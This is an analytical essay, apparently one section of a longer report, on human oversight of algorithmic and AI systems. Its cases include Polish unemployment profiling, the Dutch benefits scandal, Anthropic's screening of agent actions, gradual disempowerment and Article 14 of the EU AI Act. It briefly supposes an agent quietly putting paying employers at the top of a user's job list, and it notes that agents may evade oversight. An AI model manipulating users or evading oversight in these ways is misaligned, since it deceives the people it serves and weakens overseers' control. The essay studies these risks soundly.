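Clerks in Poland could change an unemployed person's profile if they thought it was wrong, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The profiles were probably wrong more often than that. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the system used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions they made in advance. It is hard to believe that clerks who examined each profile carefully would have agreed with it more than 99%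 of the time. Clerks may have had more influence than the rate suggests, though, because those who had learned how the answers affected the score could steer the score during the interview.

Clerks could override the system's assessment, but an unemployed person could not make them do so. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the law gave unemployed people no right to know how the system had assessed them, to challenge the result or to demand that a human intervene. They therefore lost some control over how they could look for work. The system affected the clerks' own lives much less, but the job centres lost some of their ability to fit their help to each person.

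Profiling also made it harder for citizens collectively to challenge how services were allocated. Whether a school leaver or an older worker with a bad back should get a training place first is a political question. Before profiling, the law listed the groups that could use particular services. These categories were crude, but citizens could read them and argue about them. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that profiling moved this choice into an algorithm that unknown experts had written and whose rules the government kept secret.

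Citizens regained this control through the courts. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. Correcting every wrong profile could have helped many people, but a clerk could not have made the rules public that way.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a system that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain mistakes or fraud. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). A civil servant then reviewed each application that the system had flagged. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the reviewers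 received no information about why an application had a high score.

A reviewer in this position has two poor options, trusting the score or searching the whole file for anything wrong. The search often turns up something minor, such as a missing signature. Knowing why the file was selected would have let the reviewer test that reason. A reviewer who learned that a file was selected partly because the mother was Moroccan, for example, could have objected.

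Amnesty International describes a loop in which the system learned from experience and flagged non-Dutch parents more and more often. Such a loop could arise even if reviewers judged every file they received accurately. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents, and 10% of each group make a mistake on the form. If the system sends reviewers 100 Dutch files and 400 non-Dutch ones, they will find about 10 mistakes by Dutch parents and 40 by non-Dutch parents. If the system then treats the unopened files as correct, non-Dutch parents will appear four times as likely to make mistakes, and the institution will reach a false and discriminatory conclusion.

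EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* describes how officials suspended the benefits of parents under investigation, who could also face heavy fines. Eychenne, in *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, estimates that the scandal may have affected between 25,000 and 35,000 families since 2012. One mother of two faced a demand for about €70,000 with no explanation.

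The scoring system was only one cause of the scandal. Eychenne also blames officials who presumed families guilty and ignored warnings. For years the tax office made parents repay a full year's benefit over small errors, and the courts accepted this until 2019. Better software would not have softened that rule. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The parents lost money, and some lost their homes or marriages. These losses took away much of their control over their own lives. They also lost the ability to answer an accusation, because the reviewer did not know the reasons for it and could not explain them. Parents without Dutch citizenship could not vote in national elections, so some of the people most at risk from the system had less say than citizens in whether the state should use it.

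### Call workers who corrected wrong scores

Officials do sometimes correct a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened after the county gave these workers a risk-scoring tool. For each child connected to a report, the tool estimates how likely another report is and how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. The worker sees the highest score. If the score for removal is 18 or more out of 20, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

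For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the information about families' history with child welfare services, making some scores too high and others too low, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare how workers responded to right and wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They weren't simply ignoring the tool, though. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that workers' decisions had moved closer to the tool's recommendations after the county introduced it.

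The workers could do this partly because they had other evidence. They had spoken to the caller, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that they could look up a family's correct history in the county's records. But Polish clerks also met the people they were profiling, so this kind of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. The call workers had to decide about every report themselves, and 7.5% of reports came with no score, which must have kept them in practice. For most reports they could also disagree with the tool without anyone's approval. The World Economic Forum article warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers have to defend every departure from a recommendation.

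This is good evidence that people can stop a system's errors, but it comes from one county, and the workers, though less likely to follow wrong scores, still followed some. These errors were also easier to catch because workers could check the records, for example to see how often the county had investigated a family. They couldn't use records to judge whether the tool should be measuring the likelihood of removal. That likelihood depends partly on what the county does. If its staff remove children from poor families more readily than from rich ones, the tool will rate poor families as riskier even if its data contain no mistakes. A worker can overrule the score in a particular case, but the tool's designers have still decided what it measures.

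Workers may also give some scores much more weight than others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This may be sensible, since a mid-range score gives them little information, but it means that a tool probably has the most influence in cases where an investigation, or the lack of one, could do the most harm.

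### The moral crumple zone

Suppose a call worker closes a case that the tool gave a high score of 19, and the child is later hurt. The file will show that the worker closed the case despite the score. A colleague who closed a low-scoring case with the same result could at least cite the tool's score in their defence. A worker who thinks about this may defer to the score to protect themselves, even if they trust their own judgement more.

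A person who defers to an automated system can still be blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person has little control over the system but absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although they had acted on what the panel showed.

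People in this position are sometimes partly to blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but the company faced no criminal charge. It seems fair to hold the driver partly responsible, but less fair that only the driver was prosecuted.

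Blaming the official closest to a decision can also fail to help the people affected. If the Dutch tax office had dismissed a reviewer over a ruined family, the system would still have used citizenship to flag other families. An inquiry can avoid this by examining the people responsible for the system. The Robodebt commission had to establish who had designed the scheme and why, and how the government had handled complaints about it.

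### Research led by Claude

These public systems scored people or calculated debts, but agents can also carry out the work that follows. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% a few months earlier, and collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work was fully autonomous. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

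Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that an AI system that "leads" makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. In the ordinary coding sessions Anthropic studied, people still made most such decisions.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A billion decisions a month is more than 370 a second, so people cannot be reading them individually. At this scale, human supervisors mostly have to set goals, decide what the screening should block, and examine results and a small sample of actions.

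The number of blocked actions, like the rate at which Claude Code users interrupt the agent, is a poor measure of the quality of supervision unless we also know how many harmful actions the agents attempted. Even perfect screening would not ensure that Anthropic's researchers had chosen the direction of their own research.

Suppose Claude considers twenty possible experiments and recommends three, and a researcher approves them. All three are safe and worthwhile, so the screening has nothing to block. The researcher is in much the same position as the procurement director with the ranked list, but is far better placed than a Polish clerk. The researcher knows the field and can ask Claude why it passed over the other seventeen, or run one of those to see what happens. Colleagues can also retrain the model. But Claude's explanation may not give the real reason, and expertise may not be enough,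 since the analysts who worked with Claude on the farming task were experts too.

The head of a university laboratory can stay in charge without checking every measurement, by choosing the questions and knowing the subject well enough to notice an odd answer. Anthropic's researchers could do the same, so the 26% figure doesn't show that they have lost control of their work. It would be more informative to know how often they reject a direction Claude proposes, and how often they already had their own in mind. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, so its staff partly depend on Claude to find out how much they have delegated.

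Anthropic itself says that AI developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The pace of the work makes such oversight harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believes that much of the speed-up comes from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If Anthropic's staff have to settle twice as many questions a month, they have half as long to think about each one, unless they leave more of them to Claude.

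This research also affects people outside Anthropic, and whether they have any control over where it leads is a larger question than whether Anthropic's staff supervise it well. For now they can examine little of it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR has already had considerable access, and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

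## Can a society lose control of its direction even if people supervise every agent?

METR can tell the public how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but this does not give the public control over the research's direction. A whole society could similarly lack control over its own direction, even if every AI agent in it had a competent overseer.

Suppose a city's planning office, its largest bank and its newspaper each give work to an AI agent with a careful human supervisor. The planning agent recommends approving applications with complete paperwork, which large developers usually have. The bank's agent recommends lending to firms with long repayment records, which are mostly the same developers. The newspaper's agent drafts stories from press releases, which small builders don't write. All three supervisors check the work and find it accurate and sensible. Ten years later, hardly any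 small builders are left, although nobody in the city voted for this or even considered it.

In the collective version of the erosion argument, each delegation may be reasonable and well supervised, yet together they may leave a public unable to steer its institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event behind it. An overseer would therefore have no obvious moment to press the stop button.

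Small builders also disappeared from many cities before anyone used AI agents, so the argument needs a reason to think agents make such drift more likely or harder to reverse. Two possible reasons are that institutions will need people less and that many people will rely on the same few AI models.

### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thinking, so whoever is in charge cannot neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because no society has ever been without it.

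In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People use their wages to buy things like coffee, which makes it worthwhile for farmers, drivers and baristas to supply it. If AI systems did most of the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers. Companies would then have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and strikes would achieve little because employers could quickly replace the strikers.

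Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do that other work too. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay well off through shares or government payments, but more and more economic activity has nothing to do with what they want. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. The milder outcome might be harder to resist, since incomes could rise throughout and few people would have an obvious reason to complain.

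Culture also depends on people, because beliefs and customs have had to spread from person to person. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them, which limits how harmful a widespread belief can be. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this did little harm. The example shows that a pattern can persist partly because AI models reproduce it easily, but not that a whole culture could stop serving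 people. The claim about culture is probably the most speculative part of their argument.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A government that treats people badly enough has to worry that its soldiers will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state to today's rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income, need taxpayers less and tend to be less answerable to them. If most revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits, and AI systems did much of the policing and administration, other states could also come to need their citizens less and become less answerable to them. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing ones mean.

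Even a healthy state might fail to correct an unhealthy economy. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since people's influence over the economy would rest entirely on their influence over the state. Companies can also use economic power against the state, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes.

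None of this requires a plot by AI systems or anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to those that give their agents more freedom. If the city's bank took three days to check each loan and its rival took three minutes, borrowers would probably go to the rival. Society could also drift away from what people want even if every agent followed its instructions. An overseer who compared an agent's work with its instructions would find nothing wrong.

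It may be hard to tell how far this has gone. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that there is no widely accepted way to measure it. They also describe theories in which, past some threshold, people no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take decisions back. For instance, a planning office that had not trained a planner for fifteen years could hardly keep working if it switched off its agent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. But, as with the coding sessions, such figures could miss decisions in which people merely deferred to an agent.

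### Algocracy and the people who run the systems

Public decisions could lose their legitimacy, which gives a government the right to impose them, even if institutions still needed people. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Such a system may still have human supervisors throughout. Danaher argues that procedures are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

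Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results were all that mattered, a country should hand power to whichever group was most likely to achieve them. Estlund replies that people are entitled to a justification they can follow. Danaher thinks both results and procedures matter, and that an algorithm favoured for its good results may be even harder to follow than a committee of experts.

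Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf, so very different products end up side by side. This saves space, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher doesn't mind this much in a warehouse, but he worries about cases such as a tax office that tells people only that its software picks out likely evaders. In his view, people must also be able to examine and challenge the factors the software uses, though they needn't understand every detail. This is hard because companies and agencies keep their systems secret, some systems learn rules that no programmer wrote, and each new system is built on many others.

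Danaher does not conclude that governments should get rid of these systems. An understaffed tax office that uses them to catch more evaders can raise more money for public services. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from prejudiced officials, though he points out that designers can build their own prejudices into it. He considers having humans review the algorithms, but doubts that this would be enough.

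*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights and deny the public what it is owed. This seems largely right. Juries in many countries give no reasons for their verdicts, and few people think this makes the verdicts illegitimate, partly because defendants can appeal. The secrecy of Poland's profiling rules was much worse because unemployed people had no right to challenge their profiles. But opacity is a problem for collective autonomy even if it violates nobody's rights. Voters who cannot find out why their city keeps approving large developments will struggle to know what to demand at the next election.

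Danaher argues that even the people who design an algocracy's software may not understand it, so they may not be its real rulers. If they did understand it, he says, the result would be an epistocracy of programmers. The philosopher Seth Lazar pays more attention to people with this kind of power. In *Power and AI*, he argues that good ends are not enough to justify someone's power. It also matters how they use it and whether they are the right person to have it.

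Suppose one company supplies the model behind planning agents in 300 cities. The company could update the model and, within a week, change what gets built in all of them. The update might improve every decision, but residents could still reasonably ask who gave the company this job. Pettit sees freedom as non-domination, and on his view the residents would be like people with a kind master unless they could check what the company did.

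### Nine evaluators and one model

When people rely on the same model, it can also determine their collective decisions without anyone intending it. Suppose a panel of nine evaluators has to choose between two equally defensible ways to measure which neighbourhoods most need new housing. Each works alone with the same AI model, the model leans towards one option, and the majority decides.

In the randomised trial with analysts, people chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If each of the nine evaluators independently has an 86% chance of choosing the option the model favours, the probability that at least five of them do, and so form a majority, is about 99.6%. This is the sum of C(9, k) × 0.86^k × 0.14^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k evaluators out of nine. If each evaluator were equally likely to choose either option, the probability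 would be 50%.

| Chance that each evaluator follows the model | Chance that a majority does | Chance that all nine do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 73% | 1% |
| 70% | 90% | 4% |
| 86% | 99.6% | 26% |

Voting therefore magnifies a leaning that voters share. About 996 of 1,000 such panels would choose the option the model favoured, compared with about half without the model.

The panels agree because the evaluators share a model, not just because a model influences each of them. Suppose the nine evaluators used nine different models, each equally likely to lean either way, regardless of the others. Each evaluator would still follow their own model 86% of the time, and would have lost just as much control over their own judgement. But the leans would tend to cancel out, and the majority would be equally likely to choose either option.

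The shared model can sway the panel even if some members don't use it. Moon and Boudreaux analyse collective decisions in terms of coalitions, and on this panel any five members who agree can decide the outcome. If only five of the nine used the model and the other four chose at random, the majority would still go the model's way about 92% of the time.

When a question has a right answer, sharing a model can also remove one of the main benefits of a panel. Nine people usually make different mistakes, so the majority can outvote one member's error. If they all rely on the same model and it is wrong, they may all make the same mistake.

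These calculations depend on strong assumptions. The 86% comes from analysts who were new to farming and whose agent had instructions to take a side, so evaluators who had worked on housing for years might follow a model much less often. The rate may also differ between questions. If everyone followed the model on half of the questions and 72% did on the other half, the average would still be 86%, but a majority would follow the model about 96% of the time.

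Real evaluators also talk to each other, so one person who objects to a measure might persuade the other eight. But discussion could also make things worse, because someone with doubts may drop them on hearing that everyone else independently reached the same conclusion, without knowing that those conclusions had a common source.

The 50% baseline is also generous to people without AI, because it treats their judgments as independent. Nine planners who went to the same university may already favour the same measure, in which case the model would replace one shared preference with another. But graduates of one university rarely sit on the panels of 300 cities, whereas a single model could easily advise all of them.

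### What might keep institutions responsive

Competition between AI companies could help with shared leans, since models that lean in different ways would partly cancel each other out. But it is unclear how differently competing models lean, and Koralus worried that models trained on the same data would closely resemble one another. Customers might also all buy whichever model was best. Competition does much less when each agent has a sensible reason to favour the same outcome. The city's bank and planning office could use rival models and still both favour large developers.

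Elections, courts and unions are a more serious problem for the collective argument. In the Polish, Australian and Dutch cases, courts and other outsiders brought about changes that the agencies' own officials had not. But the changes took years, and each case involved an identifiable scheme and identifiable victims. The city's residents can identify neither, since no agency decided to get rid of small builders.

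Unions can bargain over how employers use AI before it does much harm. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. Kulveit and colleagues could cite this in support of their own argument, because the strike worked only because the studios still needed writers.

However, need is probably not the main reason institutions respond to people. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians in most democracies are careful with pensions because pensioners vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still among the most democratic countries. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers.

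These examples should make people less confident in Kulveit and colleagues' prediction, but they don't refute it. Pensioners live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to become pensioners themselves. Norway still needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy while needing hardly anyone's work, so we can't tell from history whether it would succeed.

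The prediction also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has advanced quickly so far, but institutions could keep needing people even if the technology never stalls, for instance because patients want a human nurse or a law requires a human judge. Whether they do is partly a political choice that citizens can still make.

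Agents could also make it easier for citizens to act together. A tenants' group with no lawyer could have an agent read a 900-page planning report, find the page that affects their street and translate it into the six languages the tenants speak. Before a public meeting, an agent could collect the arguments on each side and show people where they actually disagree. In the city, residents might use agents to compare ten years of planning decisions with the bank's published lending figures and discover why the small builders had gone, which no single overseer could have done.

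This seems the most promising reply to the collective argument, though it has limits. Developers can also use agents, and can afford more of them. Officials who receive 40,000 well-written objections may suspect that a few people produced them all, and stop reading. If most residents asked the same model what to think of a development, their objections could also reflect the model's bias as much as their own views.

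### How experts rate the loss of human agency

In late 2025, 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. They assessed the severity only of risks they knew about, and 127 of them listed loss of human agency and autonomy as an area of expertise. That risk was not among the five they rated most severe, so its average score was no higher than the 3.44 given to the fifth, false information, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It was also not among the five risks that experts most often picked as a top concern.

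The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Such an outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts were more worried about power becoming concentrated among those who own or control AI systems, which is closer to Lazar's concern. This risk averaged 3.47, with an 18% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no further measures and 11% if they made cost-effective efforts. Almost a quarter of the experts put it among their top three concerns.

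The lower rating for loss of agency is only weak evidence against the collective argument. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, but had no category for loss of autonomy. An expert who expected people to become richer while losing influence would have had trouble recording this on the scale. According to the study, severe harm may also be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for a gradual process. One expert expected loss of agency to be badly neglected during those five years, even though that period might offer the only chance to prevent the worst.

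On the other hand, the experts may have overestimated all the risks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do.

The experts disagreed about who should prevent the loss of agency. One held AI users primarily responsible and hoped that better education and critical thinking would help. Another thought developers were mainly responsible because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. If the collective argument is even partly right, educating users will not be enough, because each of the nine evaluators could think critically about their own choice without knowing that 299 other panels were making the same one.

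### Supervising agents and governing their use

Someone who supervises a single agent can still prevent some collective losses. The planning office's overseer could notice that the agent had left residents' objections out of its summaries, which would restore a little of the public's say. They could also review a year of decisions together and find that the agent had rejected most applications from small builders, a pattern that no individual application shows. But the overseer would have to think to look for it, and might conclude that the agent had applied the council's paperwork rule correctly.

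No overseer in the city could see the combined effect of the planning office, the bank and the newspaper. An overseer who checked only one panel's work also could not find a lean shared by many panels, because it appears only when someone compares them. Overseers could see other collective losses but would have no authority to act on them. The person who supervises the planning agent cannot decide that the office should keep training human planners, or that one company should not supply 300 cities.

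Dealing with these losses requires power over whether and where institutions use agents, and who runs them. A council might let an agent check whether applications are complete but not recommend which ones to approve. It might keep certain decisions, such as the city's long-term plan, for elected members and their staff. It might also refuse a supplier that would not let the council examine or replace the model. These choices would affect what gets built even if the agent never made a mistake. They would also give voters someone to hold responsible, which voters lack when the change results from thousands of separate recommendations.

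Some of these decisions have little to do with AI systems themselves. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's account of the expert study, suggests that problems such as market concentration and the replacement of human labour may call for competition policy and labour protections as well as limits on the models. Likewise, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, much of the work will probably be managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

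Public control over deployment can fail too. The council may not understand what it is buying, or may listen more to developers than to residents. It also faces competitive pressure, as the bank does. If it insists that human planners read every application, developers may take their money to a city that gives an answer overnight. A national government could set the same rule for every city, but it might then lose the investment to other countries.

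## What oversight does the law require, and whose autonomy does it protect?

A city that restricts AI agents may lose investment to its neighbour, but the European Union can set one rule for 27 countries. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mainly through Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

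### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with the help of suitable screens and controls. An audit at the end of the year would therefore not be enough. Under paragraph 2, the aim of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

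Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where it is used. It also divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

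- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- (b) remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular case, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

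This is close to Passi and Singh's list of what a supervisor needs, though providers have to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

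The word "autonomy" appears only once in Article 14, where it refers to the AI system's autonomy. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, does connect oversight with respect for personal autonomy. Protecting fundamental rights such as privacy also protects part of a person's autonomy. But an overseer could protect every job applicant from discrimination without giving any of them a say in how the employer chooses.

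The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out further duties for deployers. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

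Two of these duties help groups as well as individuals. An employer must inform workers' representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, which gives a union the chance to object. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register. Registration helps citizens find out that a system exists, though it would not have revealed the secret rules that Polish job centres used to profile unemployed people.

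### Automation bias in the law

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is, as far as they know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although overseers can also go wrong by trusting software too little. They think this may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, with legislators more worried about people who wrongly follow a machine than about people who wrongly overrule it. But this focus protects the overseer's power to decide. A job applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejects against the software's advice is no better off because a human made the mistake.

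The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Just putting a warning on the screen would probably achieve little, since programmers who had heard of problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias.

The provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. If an employer gives one recruiter 500 applications a day, even a very good interface will not make the recruiter read them all. The AI Act mentions automation bias only among providers' duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the deployer's duty to train and support overseers as covering automation bias too.

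Automation bias would also be hard to prove. A single bad approval would not be enough, because the overseer may have had their own reasons for it. A court would probably need a psychologist to examine the working conditions and the records, such as timestamps showing that someone had approved forty rejections in a minute.

Often there is also no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider states that its hiring software will select members of every group at least 80% as often as those of the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, the software picks three women and four men, a ratio of 75%. The overseer might see discrimination or might reason that one more woman would have made the rates equal. If they let the selection stand, it is hard to tell whether they judged it fair or just deferred to the software.

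### When the rules apply

In December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

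| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems meant for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

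The exception for older systems leaves a large gap. If a company starts selling CV-sorting software in November 2027, Article 14 may never apply to it unless the company significantly changes the software's design.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The Act presumes that a system meeting these standards complies with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people whom those systems assess in the meantime might object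 to waiting for its protection.

### How well the Act fits general-purpose agents

The Act classifies an AI system largely by the use its provider intends. This suits a program that only sorts CVs better than an agent that can sort CVs and also book flights. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in 2026, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the same guidelines, adding a human to the process does not stop a system from being high-risk. If several agents feed information into a system that makes decisions, the guidelines treat the whole arrangement as one system.

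But foreseeable misuse is not part of a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The firm therefore advises providers to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they want their product to count as high-risk. A company could exclude recruitment in its terms while knowing that some managers will use its agent to recruit. The Act would then treat an employer who repurposed the agent as its provider. The employer could hardly fulfil the provider's duty, because it cannot redesign another company's agent.

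Ana, who used an agent to look for jobs, would get even less from Article 14. Her agent falls outside the high-risk category, which covers systems that help employers choose people. She is not a deployer either, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. So the Act regulates how an employer supervises its software, but not whether Ana can see which adverts her agent discarded.

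Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulation by any AI system, but only if the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably not cover an agent that quietly put paying employers at the top of Ana's list. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on liability, consumer protection and cybercrime could also push developers towards agents that people can oversee. For users like Ana, consumer law may well matter more than Article 14.

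Even when an agent is clearly high-risk, complying with Article 14 may be hard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the article assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. It adds that deployers are not clearly required to set up complex oversight, since their duty to monitor requires little more than watching the system and suspending it when serious risks arise. Standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on logging, transparency and oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that this standard will have to address the risk that agents evade oversight.

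*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes a framework for overseeing agents in advance and matches its design goals to the clauses of Article 14. For example, it connects "inspectability" with the overseer's ability to understand and monitor the system. This matching is a good reason to think an agent could satisfy the wording of the law, but it does not show that a person with a normal workload would understand what the agent was about to do.

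### When a score counts as a decision

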